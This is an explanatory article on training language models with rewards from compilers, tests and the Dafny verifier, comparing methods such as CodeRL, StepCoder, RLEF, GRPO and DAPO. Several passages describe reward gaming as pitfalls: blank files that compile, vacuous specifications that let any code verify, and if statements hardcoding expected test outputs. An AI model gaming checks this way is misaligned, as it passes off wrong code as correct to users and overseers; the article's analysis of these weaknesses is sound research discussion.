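# Reinforcement learning from hierarchical automatic checks for code and formal specifications

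## Code, specifications, automatic checks and the two ways of training

Reinforcement learning from automatic checks trains a language model using scores from software instead of a person. The model writes a program, or a formal description of what a program should do. A compiler, test suite or other tool then checks the output, and the resulting score determines how training changes the model. Code suits this approach well because tools for finding faults in it existed long before language models. Many methods arrange these tools in a hierarchy, from quick, shallow checks to slow, deep ones, and give an output some credit for each level it passes.

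The older way of teaching a model to write code is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains it to reproduce reference outputs one token (a word, a fragment of a word or a symbol) at a time. Researchers usually apply SFT first and reinforcement learning afterwards. They want to know how much the reinforcement learning adds, and whether the improvement carries over to tasks unlike those in training.

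### One method and its specification

Much of this research uses Dafny, a programming language that comes with a verifier: a tool that tries to prove that a program meets its specification on every permitted input. The specification is a formal statement of what the program must do. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SpecRL*, explain the vocabulary with a method that finds the largest number in an array. A slightly simpler version looks like this:

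```
method Max(a: array<int>) returns (m: int)
  requires a.Length > 0
  ensures exists k :: 0 <= k < a.Length && m == a[k]
  ensures forall k :: 0 <= k < a.Length ==> a[k] <= m
{
  m := a[0];
  var i := 1;
  while i < a.Length
    invariant 1 <= i <= a.Length
    invariant exists k :: 0 <= k < i && m == a[k]
    invariant forall k :: 0 <= k < i ==> a[k] <= m
  {
    if a[i] > m { m := a[i]; }
    i := i + 1;
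  }
}
```

The `requires` line is a precondition, which must be true when the method is called. The `ensures` lines are postconditions, which must be true when it returns. Dafny's official tutorial presents this as a division of labour in which callers must establish the precondition, the method's writer must establish the postconditions, and each may assume what the other has established. Here the caller supplies an array with at least one element, and the method returns a value `m` that equals some element of the array and that no element exceeds. Without the `exists` postcondition, a method that returned 100 for the array 3, 1, 4, 1, 5 would also comply. The specification would then be weak, meaning that the program satisfies it but it also permits wrong behaviour.

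Dafny checks all of this without running the method. The proof has to cover every array, and so any number of iterations, which is why the loop needs `invariant` lines. A loop invariant is a statement that is true when execution reaches the loop and true again after every pass through its body. On 3, 1, 4, 1, 5, for example, when `i` reaches 3, `m` is 4, the largest of the first three elements. The invariants generalise this to every array and every value of `i`.

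Dafny generates proof obligations from the annotated method, which are the logical conditions that the verifier must establish before it accepts a program. The element `a[0]` has to exist, which follows from the precondition. The invariants have to hold at the start, when `i` is 1 and `m` is `a[0]`, and each pass through the loop has to preserve them. When the loop stops, `i` equals `a.Length`, and substituting this into the last two invariants gives the postconditions. The loop also has to terminate, which it does because `a.Length - i` shrinks with every pass and cannot fall below zero. An automated solver can prove all of these obligations for a method as small as `Max`.

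Without the three `invariant` lines, the method still computes the maximum, but the proof fails. So a verification error does not show that the code is wrong. According to the tutorial, verification errors occur mainly because the code and the specification disagree, or because they agree but the tool cannot prove it.

### Three kinds of output

`Max` can serve as three different exercises, depending on which of its lines the model has to write.

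In ordinary code generation, the model receives a description in plain English and writes only the executable code, without the `requires`, `ensures` and `invariant` lines. Because there is no formal specification to prove the code against, it is usually judged by tests.

In specification synthesis, the code already exists. Huang and colleagues remove all the annotations from a working Dafny program and ask the model to put back preconditions, postconditions and invariants without changing the signature or the body. This is useful because Dafny checks each method separately and ignores the bodies of the methods it calls. When Dafny checks a program that calls `Max`, it can rely only on the `ensures` lines of `Max`. If those lines omit that `m` is an element of the array, Dafny cannot prove anything in the calling program that depends on that fact, even if the body of `Max` is correct.

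The hardest task is writing code together with its proof. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, keep the specification fixed, replace the body with a placeholder, and ask the model to write the implementation, along with the invariants and other annotations that the proof needs. They also train on an easier variant that provides correct code and asks only for the annotations, since most base models are far weaker at proofs than at programming. Tan (2026), in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, a master's thesis at MIT, uses the word "vericoding" for producing code, specification and proof that fit together, and points out that each can fail by itself. Code may compile but do the wrong thing, a specification may be vacuous, and a proof may fail even though the code and specification are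 nearly right.

A successful proof shows a good deal about the code if somebody else fixed the specification in advance, but it may show almost nothing if the model wrote the specification itself. The model could write a specification that requires nothing, and any code would then meet it.

### What each check establishes

Checks usually run in the order parse, compile, run, test, prove. For each check, the last column gives a faulty `Max` that passes all the earlier checks but fails that one.

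| Check | What a pass establishes | What it leaves open | A version of `Max` that fails here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parse | The text follows the grammar of the language | Whether names and types fit together | A closing brace is missing |
| Compile | Names and types are consistent, and an executable program comes out | Whether the program crashes or runs forever | The code assigns a piece of text to `m` |
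| Run | The program finishes without crashing on the inputs supplied | Whether its answers are right | The loop goes one element too far |
| Test | The answers are right on the tested inputs | All other inputs | The comparison is `<` instead of `>` |
| Prove | The postconditions hold on every input that the precondition allows | Whether the specification, with any assumptions in the file, captures the intended task | The scan starts with `m` at 0, and every test array contains a positive number |

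Faults like the one in the last row are a reason to use proofs. A `Max` that starts from 0 gives the right answer on any array with a positive number, but returns 0 instead of −1 for the array −3, −1. A test suite can easily leave out arrays with only negative numbers. Ma and colleagues note that tests cover only a fraction of the possible inputs, so a model can pass them and still be wrong on the rest.

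Code that does not parse cannot compile, and code that does not compile cannot run, so the later checks can be skipped after an early failure. Testing and proving are not ordered in this way, because a program can pass either one and fail the other. A correct `Max` without invariants passes every test but fails the proof, while a wrong program with a weak specification can pass the proof and fail a test. A proof attempt can also time out, which leaves the program's correctness undecided even if a reward function scores it as a failure. Tan lists the possible outcomes as parse error, compile error, verification error, timeout and verified.

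The order of the checks is also partly a choice. According to Dafny's reference manual, `dafny resolve` parses and type-checks a file, `dafny verify` does the same and then attempts the proofs, and `dafny build` translates the program into a language such as C# or Python and compiles it. By default, `dafny build` runs the verifier before compiling. Tan switched this off so that training checked whether a program built before attempting a proof. The obvious reason is to save time. In Huang and colleagues' training runs, verification alone took more than half of the time spent on Dafny's checks.

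### Matching a reference or passing a check

Write $x$ for the prompt, $y^\star$ for a reference output of $T$ tokens, and $\pi_\theta$ for the model, whose parameters $\theta$ training adjusts. SFT minimises the loss

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta\left(y^\star_t \mid x, y^\star_{<t}\right).$$

Each term in the loss depends on the probability the model assigns to the next reference token, given the prompt and the preceding reference tokens. A token with probability 0.5 adds 0.69 to the loss, and one with probability 0.01 adds 4.61. The loss is lowest when the model assigns probability 1 to every reference token.

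This gives the model something to learn from every token, but it only teaches the model to resemble the reference. Suppose that the reference for `Max` scans from left to right. A program that scans backwards from the last element is just as correct, yet SFT works against it, since raising the probability of `m := a[0]` lowers the probability of every other way to begin. The loss also doesn't distinguish serious differences from harmless ones. Writing `<` for `>` makes `Max` return the minimum, but this changes only one token, as an unusual variable name might. Huang and colleagues add that a model trained this way inherits the errors and gaps of its reference data.

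Reinforcement learning needs prompts and a checker, but no reference outputs. The model samples its own output $y$, the checker computes a reward $r(x,y)$, and training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\Big],$$

where $\mathcal{D}$ is the collection of training prompts. A reward is verifiable if a program computes it from the output, with no human rater or learned judge. The name reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR) comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), which took the existing objective for learning from human feedback and put a verification function in place of the learned reward model. The simplest version is a binary reward, 1 for passing the final check and 0 for anything else. Under it the backward-scanning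 `Max` earns 1, as does any other program that passes, whether or not anybody has written it before.

The subtracted term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the model's distribution over outputs has moved from that of a reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, usually the SFT model from which reinforcement learning started. The weight $\beta$ sets how strongly this movement is penalized. *DeepSeekMath* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) set $\beta$ to 0.04 and Huang and colleagues set it to 0.001. Tan removed the penalty altogether, as did *Listwise Policy Optimization* (2026), following other recent work. The penalty was originally meant, in part, to keep models from exploiting the errors of a learned reward model. A compiler has no learned errors, which may be why some researchers now omit the penalty, although automatic checks have gaps of their own.

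The checker itself can be any program at all, because training never has to differentiate it. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) gives the standard estimate of the gradient of the expected reward, leaving out the KL term:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big].$$

In reinforcement learning, the reward only weights outputs that the model has sampled. Shao and colleagues express SFT and reinforcement learning in one formula, in which both adjust the log-probability of some text. SFT takes the text from a reference set and gives it a weight of 1, whereas reinforcement learning takes it from the model and gives it a weight that depends on the reward. Reinforcement learning can accept any passing output, but it can make such outputs more frequent only if the model already produces one now and then.

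### Scoring outputs against their group

A raw reward is a poor weight because it doesn't account for how hard the prompt was. Passing a task should change the model a lot if it nearly always fails that task, and little if it always passes. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), for years the default algorithm for language models, addresses this by training another network, the critic, to predict the reward from a partial output. The critic is typically about as large as the model itself. Predicting the reward is also difficult in this field, as Tan notes, because half a program gives little indication of whether the verifier will accept the whole.

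Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues introduced, has no critic. For each prompt it samples a group of $G$ rollouts, a rollout being one complete output, and compares their rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$ with one another. The advantage of rollout $i$ is its reward minus the group mean, divided by the group's standard deviation:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

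With a single reward at the end of the output, every token in the rollout receives the same advantage. Training makes the tokens of a rollout more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. To keep one update from changing the model too much, GRPO borrows a device from PPO. Let $\rho$ be the probability of a token under the updated model divided by its probability under the model that sampled it. The quantity to maximise, averaged over tokens and rollouts, is

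$$\min\big(\rho\,\hat{A}_i,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,\hat{A}_i\big),$$

minus the KL penalty where there is one. With $\varepsilon$ at 0.2, the value that Huang and colleagues use, a token with a positive advantage gains nothing further once its probability has risen by 20 per cent.

If one of four rollouts for a prompt passes, the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, and their mean is 0.25. The squared deviations are 0.5625 once and 0.0625 three times, which average to 0.1875, so the standard deviation is 0.433. The passing rollout gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433, or about +1.73, and each failing one gets −0.25 / 0.433, or about −0.58. This calculation divides the sum of squared deviations by the number of rollouts, $G = 4$. Some software divides by $G-1$ instead, which gives advantages of +1.5 and −0.5; *OR Else* (2026) lists this convention among the things that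 affect the estimate.

*Token Hidden Reward* (2025) treats the case of binary rewards, where the advantages depend only on the fraction $q$ of the group that passes. A passing rollout has an advantage of $\sqrt{(1-q)/q}$ and a failing one $-\sqrt{q/(1-q)}$. Rare successes therefore count for more, and a single pass in a group of eight has an advantage of +2.65. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) attributes this to the division by the standard deviation, which is small when nearly all the answers to a question are right or nearly all are wrong.

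If all four rollouts fail, every reward is 0, so the mean and standard deviation are 0 too. Implementations add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero, and since each reward minus the mean is 0, every advantage is 0. The model learns nothing about the task from this group, which took as much computation as any other. A KL penalty, if present, still pulls the model back towards the reference. The advantages are also 0 when all four rollouts pass, but then the model has less left to learn.

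On hard tasks, most groups contain no passing attempt. If a model solves a task once in a hundred attempts, a group of eight has no success 92 per cent of the time. Even a group of 64, the size Shao and colleagues used, has no success more than half the time. Ma and colleagues describe how attempts are wasted when a model has to write a program together with its proof, because nearly every attempt fails and a proof one step short of complete earns the same reward as a program that does not compile.

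Hierarchical rewards are meant to solve this problem. For example, four attempts at a verified `Max` might fail in different ways: one does not parse, one parses but does not compile, one compiles but crashes, and one passes all its tests but lacks an invariant. A binary reward for verification scores them all 0. Counting the levels each has passed gives 0, 1, 2 and 4, with advantages of about −1.18, −0.51, +0.17 and +1.52, so the update is no longer zero. But the program that crashes now has a positive advantage, so training makes it more likely. Because GRPO divides by the spread within the group, even tiny partial credits can have large effects. Whether the extra signal is worth that risk has to be tested by experiment, and depends on which checks earn credit and how much.

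### Measuring the result

The usual yardstick is pass@k, the share of tasks on which at least one of $k$ sampled outputs succeeds. *PythonSaga* (2024) credits the metric to Kulal and colleagues in 2019, and the standard way of estimating it to Chen and colleagues, in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021). One samples $n$ outputs for a task, with $n$ at least as large as $k$, counts the $c$ that succeed, and computes

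$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k},$$

which is one minus the chance that $k$ outputs drawn from the $n$ are all failures. The average over tasks is pass@k. If two of eight outputs succeed, the formula gives 0.25 for pass@1 and 0.79 for pass@4. A tempting shortcut is to treat the observed success rate of 0.25 as exact and compute $1 - 0.75^4$, which gives only 0.68; Chen and colleagues found that the shortcut consistently underestimates.

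An attempt can count as a success under any of the checks, so pass@1 for compiling and pass@1 for verifying are different measurements. Huang and colleagues report them separately, which matters when the training reward includes credit for compiling. Their models have 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, and Ma and colleagues' models have 1.7 to 35 billion. Scores at these sizes are good evidence of how training methods compare, but they show little about what the strongest current systems can do.

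An in-distribution test uses held-out tasks from the same source as the training tasks. A shifted, or out-of-distribution, test uses tasks that differ in kind, domain or language. Huang and colleagues train on Python programs translated into Dafny and keep 5 per cent of them for in-distribution validation. Their main test is a shifted one that uses longer programs from programming contests, often with several methods that rely on one another's specifications.

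The label "out-of-domain" covers shifts of very different sizes. Shao and colleagues apply it to a Chinese mathematics benchmark, on which GRPO raised accuracy from 84.6 to 88.8 per cent, because the reinforcement learning stage used only questions related to two English benchmarks. But the earlier SFT stage used a wider set of questions, so the model may well have already been trained on similar problems. Ma and colleagues include a test with a larger shift, using programs in Rust, where neither the language nor its verifier appeared in their training.

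## Rewarding programs that compile and pass tests, 2022 to 2024

Researchers were scoring generated code by running it before today's language models existed. In *Seq2SQL*, Zhong, Xiong and Socher (2017) trained a small neural network to turn questions into SQL, the standard language for querying databases. For the part of the query that states its conditions, the reward was −2 for an invalid query, −1 for a valid query with the wrong result and +1 for the right result. Imitation suited this part badly because it penalised correct conditions written in a different order from the reference, such as "older than 18 and male" instead of "male and older than 18". Reinforcement learning raised the share of queries with the right result from 57.1 to 59.4 per cent.

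By 2022, pretrained models wrote code that looked fluent but often did not compile. In *Compilable Neural Code Generation with Compiler Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2022) removed the last 25 tokens from Python functions and had the model CodeGPT fill them in. After supervised fine-tuning, 46.8 per cent of the completed functions compiled. They then added a reward of +1 for compiling and −1 for not compiling, and a classifier that picked the most promising of several candidates. With both additions, the share rose to 94.5 per cent.

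A reward for compiling alone is easy to exploit, because a blank Python file compiles. Wang and colleagues noted that reinforcement learning is good at finding such loopholes. To prevent this, they used a KL penalty, set a minimum output length and counted blank outputs as failures. The completions stayed about as similar to the original code as before, so the model had probably not resorted to trivial code.

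### CodeRL and the four-level scale

*CodeRL* (Le, Wang and colleagues, 2022) introduced the reward scale that several later methods copied. The scale has four levels, based on how far a program gets toward compiling and passing its tests. *CodeRL* also subtracts a baseline, the reward of the program the model writes when it always picks the most probable next token. The last two columns show the reward after this subtraction in two cases.

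| Outcome of the sampled program | Reward | If the baseline program fails a test | If the baseline program does not compile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does not compile | −1.0 | −0.7 | 0 |
| Crashes | −0.6 | −0.3 | +0.4 |
| Fails a test | −0.3 | 0 | +0.7 |
| Passes all tests | +1.0 | +1.3 | +2.0 |

On a hard problem, training can therefore make the model more likely to write a program that crashes, as it can under GRPO with partial credit. Le and colleagues intended this because they wanted the model to learn from imperfect programs that did better than its usual attempt.

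A single score for a whole program gives no hint of which tokens were at fault. One stray space can stop a Python program from running, and a uniform penalty then falls on all the correct lines too. CodeRL therefore has a critic, a smaller network that reads the problem and a sampled program and predicts which of the four outcomes will occur. Let $y^b$ be the baseline program and $\hat{q}_t$ the probability that the critic, after reading token $t$, assigns to the outcome that actually occurred. The update follows

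$$\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y^b)\big)\sum_t \hat{q}_t\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

If a program crashes, the tokens at which the critic already predicts the crash receive a larger share of the penalty. PPO's critic instead predicts the reward.

The base model was CodeT5, with 770 million parameters, and the benchmark was APPS, which has 10,000 problems from programming websites, half of them reserved for testing. After supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model solved 2.00 per cent of the test problems on the first attempt. More SFT lowered this to 1.50, apparently because of overfitting, and reinforcement learning alone lowered it to 1.64. Training on the sum of the two losses raised it from 2.00 to 2.20, or from 100 problems to 110. The gain came from medium-difficulty problems, while the score on the easiest ones fell slightly. The combined method scored 1.62 without the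 critic and 1.36 without the baseline, so the four-level scale did not help by itself.

The paper's headline figure is higher, at 2.69 per cent, but it reflects a search procedure at test time as well as training. The system runs programs on the example tests in the problem statement. It then rewrites passing programs from a promising point onwards, or tries to repair failing ones if none pass.

### Adding detail to the reward, 2023

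Shojaee, Jain and colleagues (2023) introduced PPOCoder in *Execution-based Code Generation using Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They kept the four levels and added two scores for resemblance to a reference solution. The first compares abstract syntax trees, the nested structures of statements and expressions that a parser builds, by measuring the share of the reference's sub-trees that also occur in the generated program. The second does the same for data flow, meaning which variables get their values from which others. The team trained with PPO and replaced CodeRL's additional SFT loss with a KL penalty, because they thought the SFT loss encouraged memorisation.

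PPOCoder adds these scores to the test reward, so a wrong program can get a higher reward than a correct one. A program that fails a test but matches 90 per cent of the reference on both measures gets −0.3 + 0.9 + 0.9 = 1.5. A correct program that matches 20 per cent gets 1 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 1.4. A `Max` that scans backwards is therefore at a disadvantage, as it was under SFT. The gated rewards of later years avoid this problem.

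PPOCoder raised the compilation rate of a 220-million-parameter CodeT5 from 52.1 to 97.7 per cent in code completion, where there were no tests and the reward depended on whether the code compiled and how closely it resembled the original. The share of exact matches with the original code hardly changed (42.61 to 42.63 per cent), so the improvement was mostly in what the reward measured. On APPS, Shojaee and colleagues reported that the 770-million-parameter model's score rose from 1.30 to 1.74 per cent. This may overstate the effect, because Le and colleagues list 1.30 as the score of an older CodeT5 checkpoint, and their own improved checkpoint started from 2.00.

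Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *RLTF*, made the feedback more local. When Python reports an undefined variable, it also names the line, and RLTF penalises only the tokens on that line. A timeout has no single location, so the penalty covers the whole program. A separate term rewards partial success on the tests:

$$r = -0.3 + 1.3 \times \frac{\text{tests passed}}{\text{tests run}}.$$

A program that passes half its tests gets 0.35 from this term. RLTF also generates new programs throughout training, using recent versions of the model. CodeRL trained on programs sampled beforehand, which become less representative of the model's mistakes as the model changes.

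SFT alone scored 1.30 per cent on APPS with the same size of CodeT5. Adding the four-level reward raised this to 1.37, the line penalties to 1.41 and the credit for tests passed to 1.45. The total gain was seven or eight problems in 5,000. The larger CodeGen model, with 2.7 billion parameters, improved more, from 1.64 to 2.04.

Gains this small are hard to compare across papers. CodeRL without its test-time search scores 2.20 in its own paper, while Shojaee and colleagues list CodeRL at 1.71. Liu and colleagues ran the released model with different sampling settings and got 1.30. CodeRL's reported scores also differ on MBPP, a set of short Python problems used to test performance under distribution shift. Shojaee and colleagues reported a pass@80 of 68.2 per cent against 63.0 for CodeRL, and took this as evidence that dropping the SFT loss had reduced memorisation. Liu and colleagues list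 CodeRL at 68.1, which would reduce the gap to 0.1 percentage points.

### StepCoder's curriculum and masking

Dou, Liu and colleagues (2024) made a fairer comparison in *StepCoder* by applying all these ideas except CodeRL's to one base model, the 6.7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-Coder-Instruct. They also removed faulty problems from APPS, leaving 7,456 in a set they called APPS+.

StepCoder keeps the four-level scale but changes where the model starts. Early in training, the prompt includes most of the reference solution and the model writes only the end. Once it succeeds often enough on a problem, the starting point moves back to an earlier conditional statement, and so on until the model writes the whole program. A model that almost never solves a problem from scratch may well be able to write the last few lines of a solution, so it gets some successes to learn from. When it has to write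 the middle, it has already learned to write the end. Like partial credit, this method addresses the shortage of successes, but it requires a reference solution for every problem.

StepCoder's other change is to mask code that the tests never run, which means leaving it out of the update. In one example from APPS, only 75 per cent of the program ran on the test input. The remaining quarter had no influence on the reward, but ordinary training would still make its tokens more or less likely along with the rest.

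The table gives pass@1 as a percentage. HumanEval (164 handwritten problems) and MBPP are out-of-distribution tests because the additional training used only APPS+.

| Training | APPS+ | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (the starting model) | 29.2 | 78.0 | 64.2 |
| SFT | 29.8 | 55.5 | 54.8 |
| PPO with the four-level reward | 31.7 | 78.0 | 65.0 |
| PPOCoder | 32.1 | 76.8 | 63.8 |
| RLTF | 32.7 | 76.8 | 65.2 |
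| StepCoder | 36.1 | 78.7 | 67.0 |

On APPS+, rewarding structural similarity to a reference solution raised plain PPO's score by only 0.4 points, while StepCoder raised it by 4.4. StepCoder still scored 34.6 without its curriculum and 35.5 without its masking, so either one alone produces much of the gain.

In the SFT row, performance hardly improved on familiar problems and dropped badly on the others, mostly because the programs were wrong and not just because function names had changed. Dou and colleagues concluded that SFT on a single dataset may harm a model's ability to generalise. That seems right for this run, but the two methods differed in more than the kind of feedback. The SFT learning rate was forty times the one for reinforcement learning, which also had a KL penalty. A gentler SFT run might have done less damage.

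### RLEF and learning to use error messages

In all the methods so far, the test results reach the model during training only as numbers. *RLEF* (Gehring, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) adds them to the conversation as text. The model writes a program, and the system runs it on a set of public tests. If any test fails, the model receives the errors and tries again, up to three attempts in total. When a program passes the public tests or the attempts run out, the system also runs private tests. The reward is +1 if the program passes every test and −1 otherwise, with no partial credit. A response without valid code also incurs a penalty of 0.2, because in early experiments the model sometimes produced invalid code before its final answer.

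The private tests matter because the error messages reveal expected outputs. If the tests that produce those messages also decided the reward, the model could learn to copy the outputs into its next program.

The base models were instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 with 8 and 70 billion parameters, and the benchmark was CodeContests, a collection of competitive programming problems. With up to three attempts per problem, reinforcement learning raised the smaller model's solve rate on the test set from 10.5 to 16.0 per cent and the larger one's from 27.5 to 40.1 per cent. Gehring and colleagues also fine-tuned both original models on successful conversations from the original 70B model, but this lowered their solve rates slightly, to 10.0 and 27.2 per cent. Those conversations may have contained few real repairs, since the original models often just repeated their previous program.

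For the 8B model, the improvement came entirely from using several turns. When it had to write three independent programs, training lowered its score from 11.8 to 9.7. To find out whether the models were using the error messages or just guessing again, the researchers replaced the messages with ones from a faulty solution to an unrelated problem. The trained models then repaired far fewer programs. But their chance of finding at least one correct solution in ten episodes fell only slightly, so more varied guessing also explains part of the gain.

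The skill carried over to easier benchmarks that format feedback differently. On HumanEval+, which adds tests to HumanEval, the 8B model's score rose from 63.9 to 69.5 per cent and the 70B model's from 75.0 to 80.4 per cent.

### Which choices lasted

The scores have long been overtaken. In 2022 the record on APPS was under 3 per cent. By early 2024, DeepSeek-Coder-Instruct could solve 29 per cent of the cleaned-up version before StepCoder's training began.

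Unit tests have lasted much better as a reward. *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025), a survey, lists passing all unit tests as a typical verifiable reward, and *Agent-RLVR* (2025) applies the same principle to agents that work on whole software projects. Sampling from the current model, as RLTF did, is now normal practice too. GRPO's group comparison keeps a form of CodeRL's baseline but drops its critic. Rewarding resemblance to a reference did not catch on in the same way, possibly because it had only a small effect in StepCoder's comparison.

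Whether partial credit helps remains unsettled. RLEF's largest gains came with an almost binary reward, but it started from much stronger models, which succeeded often enough to learn from success alone. *Beyond Binary* (2026) revisited the question for ordinary code.

### What passing the tests leaves open

A reward based on test results can be no better than the tests, no matter how it combines the results. Le and colleagues found a considerable gap between example tests and hidden ones, with some programs passing only the example tests. In *Process-Supervised Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used a language model to alter MBPP solutions one line at a time, and found that some of the faulty versions still passed every test. MBPP has only three tests per problem, so they had to add more before using the results as training labels. MBPP also puts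 its tests in the prompt, so a model can pass them with an `if` statement that returns the expected answers.

Hiding the tests prevents that kind of copying, and masking stops a reward from reinforcing code that no test reached. The code can still be wrong, even if the tests run every line. For example, the faulty `Max` that starts from 0 runs all its lines on the array 3, 1, 4, 1, 5 and still passes. Ma and colleagues, among others, therefore turned to verifiers, although each task then needs a formal specification as well as a program.

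## Group sampling and the dispute over what reinforcement learning adds, 2025

The methods up to RLEF all scored code by compiling or running it. Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024), in *Tülu 3*, applied the same idea to mathematics and to instructions with constraints that a program can check, and named it RLVR. The reward was 10 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. The roughly 30,000 training prompts were half mathematics problems and half instructions, with no code.

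Tülu 3 still used PPO rather than group sampling, and the critic worked best when it started from a learned reward model. After SFT and training on pairs of better and worse answers, RLVR raised the 8B model's score on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, from 84.3 to 87.6 per cent, and on the harder MATH benchmark from 42.0 to 43.7. The average over all benchmarks hardly changed (64.4 to 64.8). Runs that drifted further from the starting model usually had lower averages, so the KL penalty was still useful even though the reward contained no learned errors.

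*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) combined rule-based rewards with GRPO. The Chinese company DeepSeek first trained R1-Zero by applying GRPO directly to a pretrained base model, without SFT. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey with later updates, the reward was based only on rules for matching the right answer, executing code and following the output format. R1-Zero reasoned well, but its text was hard to read and mixed languages.

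The full DeepSeek-R1 therefore alternates between SFT and reinforcement learning. Training starts with SFT on thousands of examples, followed by GRPO with rule-based rewards. The model then generates candidate answers, a filter keeps the best, and SFT continues on about 800,000 samples, some unrelated to reasoning. A last round of reinforcement learning adds learned rewards for helpfulness and harmlessness. By October 2026, *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) described RLVR with GRPO or its variant DAPO as the standard way to improve mathematical reasoning.

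### DAPO's dynamic sampling

GRPO gets no signal from a group whose rewards are all equal. Such groups become more common as the model improves, because more prompts produce only correct answers. Fewer groups then contribute to each update, so the updates are noisier.

*DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, deals with this by sampling more. It samples 16 outputs for each prompt, counts the correct ones, and drops the group if the count is 0 or 16. The benefit comes from replacing the dropped groups, which it does by sampling new prompts until it has a full batch of mixed groups. It updates the model only after the batch is full.

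The ByteDance team tested Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B on AIME 2024, a set of 30 problems from an American mathematics competition. With plain GRPO, the model scored 30 per cent. Several other changes raised the score to 42 per cent, and dynamic sampling then raised it to 50. The team added the changes one after another, so the final eight-point gain measures the effect of dynamic sampling only in combination with the others.

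The team reported that total training time hardly changed, because a few very long outputs take up most of the generation time anyway and the model needed fewer steps. But the extra samples still take computation, and when Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared six algorithms in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, DAPO needed three to six times as many samples per batch as the others.

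The filter also changes which problems the model learns from. DAPO discards most groups for a task that the model rarely solves, but keeps nearly every group for one that it solves half the time. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) criticises this bias towards problems of middling difficulty and adapts the number of samples to the prompt. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) found that dynamic sampling increased the computation required without improving accuracy. But it describes a filter that removes individual correct answers, whereas DAPO removes only whole groups, so I would not put much weight on it as evidence against DAPO.

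A hierarchical reward would leave such a filter fewer groups to drop.

### Chu and colleagues' test with changed rules

High scores on familiar problems don't show whether the improvement carries over to unfamiliar ones. In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) concluded that it does for reinforcement learning, while supervised fine-tuning (SFT) memorizes the training data. They trained an 11-billion-parameter Llama model on two tasks and changed one rule in each for the test. In a card game, the model combines the numbers on four cards into a formula that equals 24. Jacks, queens and kings all count as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In a navigation task, the model follows written directions through a city, turning towards compass points such as "north" in training but choosing between options such as "left" and "slightly right" in the test. The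 prompt always states the current rule.

Both methods continued from the same SFT checkpoint and used the same amount of computation. SFT trained the model on expert answers. Reinforcement learning used PPO and a checker that reported mistakes and allowed further attempts. The table gives percentage scores under the changed rule. For navigation, the score is the percentage of individual steps that the model got right.

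| Task under the changed rule | Starting checkpoint | After more SFT | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card game, text | 11.5 | 3.4 | 15.0 |
| Card game, images | 11.2 | 5.6 | 14.2 |
| Navigation, text | 80.8 | 1.3 | 91.8 |
| Navigation, images | 35.7 | 2.5 | 45.0 |

The fall to 1.3 per cent plausibly happened because every expert answer used compass points, so a model could match the answers perfectly without using the rule. But the reinforcement learning run was also trained only on compass points, and it still improved under the other rule. In all four rows, SFT's losses account for most of the gap between the methods, and reinforcement learning's gains for the rest.

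Reinforcement learning produced larger gains when only the appearance of the task changed. Training on New York routes with reinforcement learning raised the navigation score in other cities from 16.7 to 77.8 per cent, while supervised fine-tuning lowered it to 11.1 per cent.

The repeated attempts account for part of the benefit. In the text card game, reinforcement learning raised the score under the changed rule by 6.0 points with up to ten attempts, but by only 0.5 with one. Chu and colleagues therefore also tried SFT on transcripts that included errors and the checker's messages. Performance under the changed rule still fell, and they concluded that SFT itself, not its data, causes the memorisation.

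SFT was still necessary in these experiments. Without it, the model wrote long, unstructured answers that the checker could not extract anything from, and every reinforcement learning run failed. Too much SFT was also a problem, because reinforcement learning could not restore performance under the changed rule when it started from a badly overfitted checkpoint.

### SWE-RL on five kinds of shifted task

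Wei, Duchenne and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-RL*, made a similar comparison with real software. They collected pull requests, which are proposed changes to a shared project, and selected ones that fix a reported bug. The model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, reads the bug report and the relevant files and writes a patch.

A wrongly formatted answer gets a reward of −1. Any other answer gets a score from 0 to 1 for its textual similarity to the patch the developers accepted. Training does not run the patch, because execution is resource-intensive and many projects lack a ready environment for it. The reward is verifiable, but it does not establish that the patch works. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that a correct fix written differently scores badly. They also tried a reward of 1 for an exact match and 0 otherwise. The average reward was still about zero at the end of training, and the model repaired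 fewer bugs than with the similarity score.

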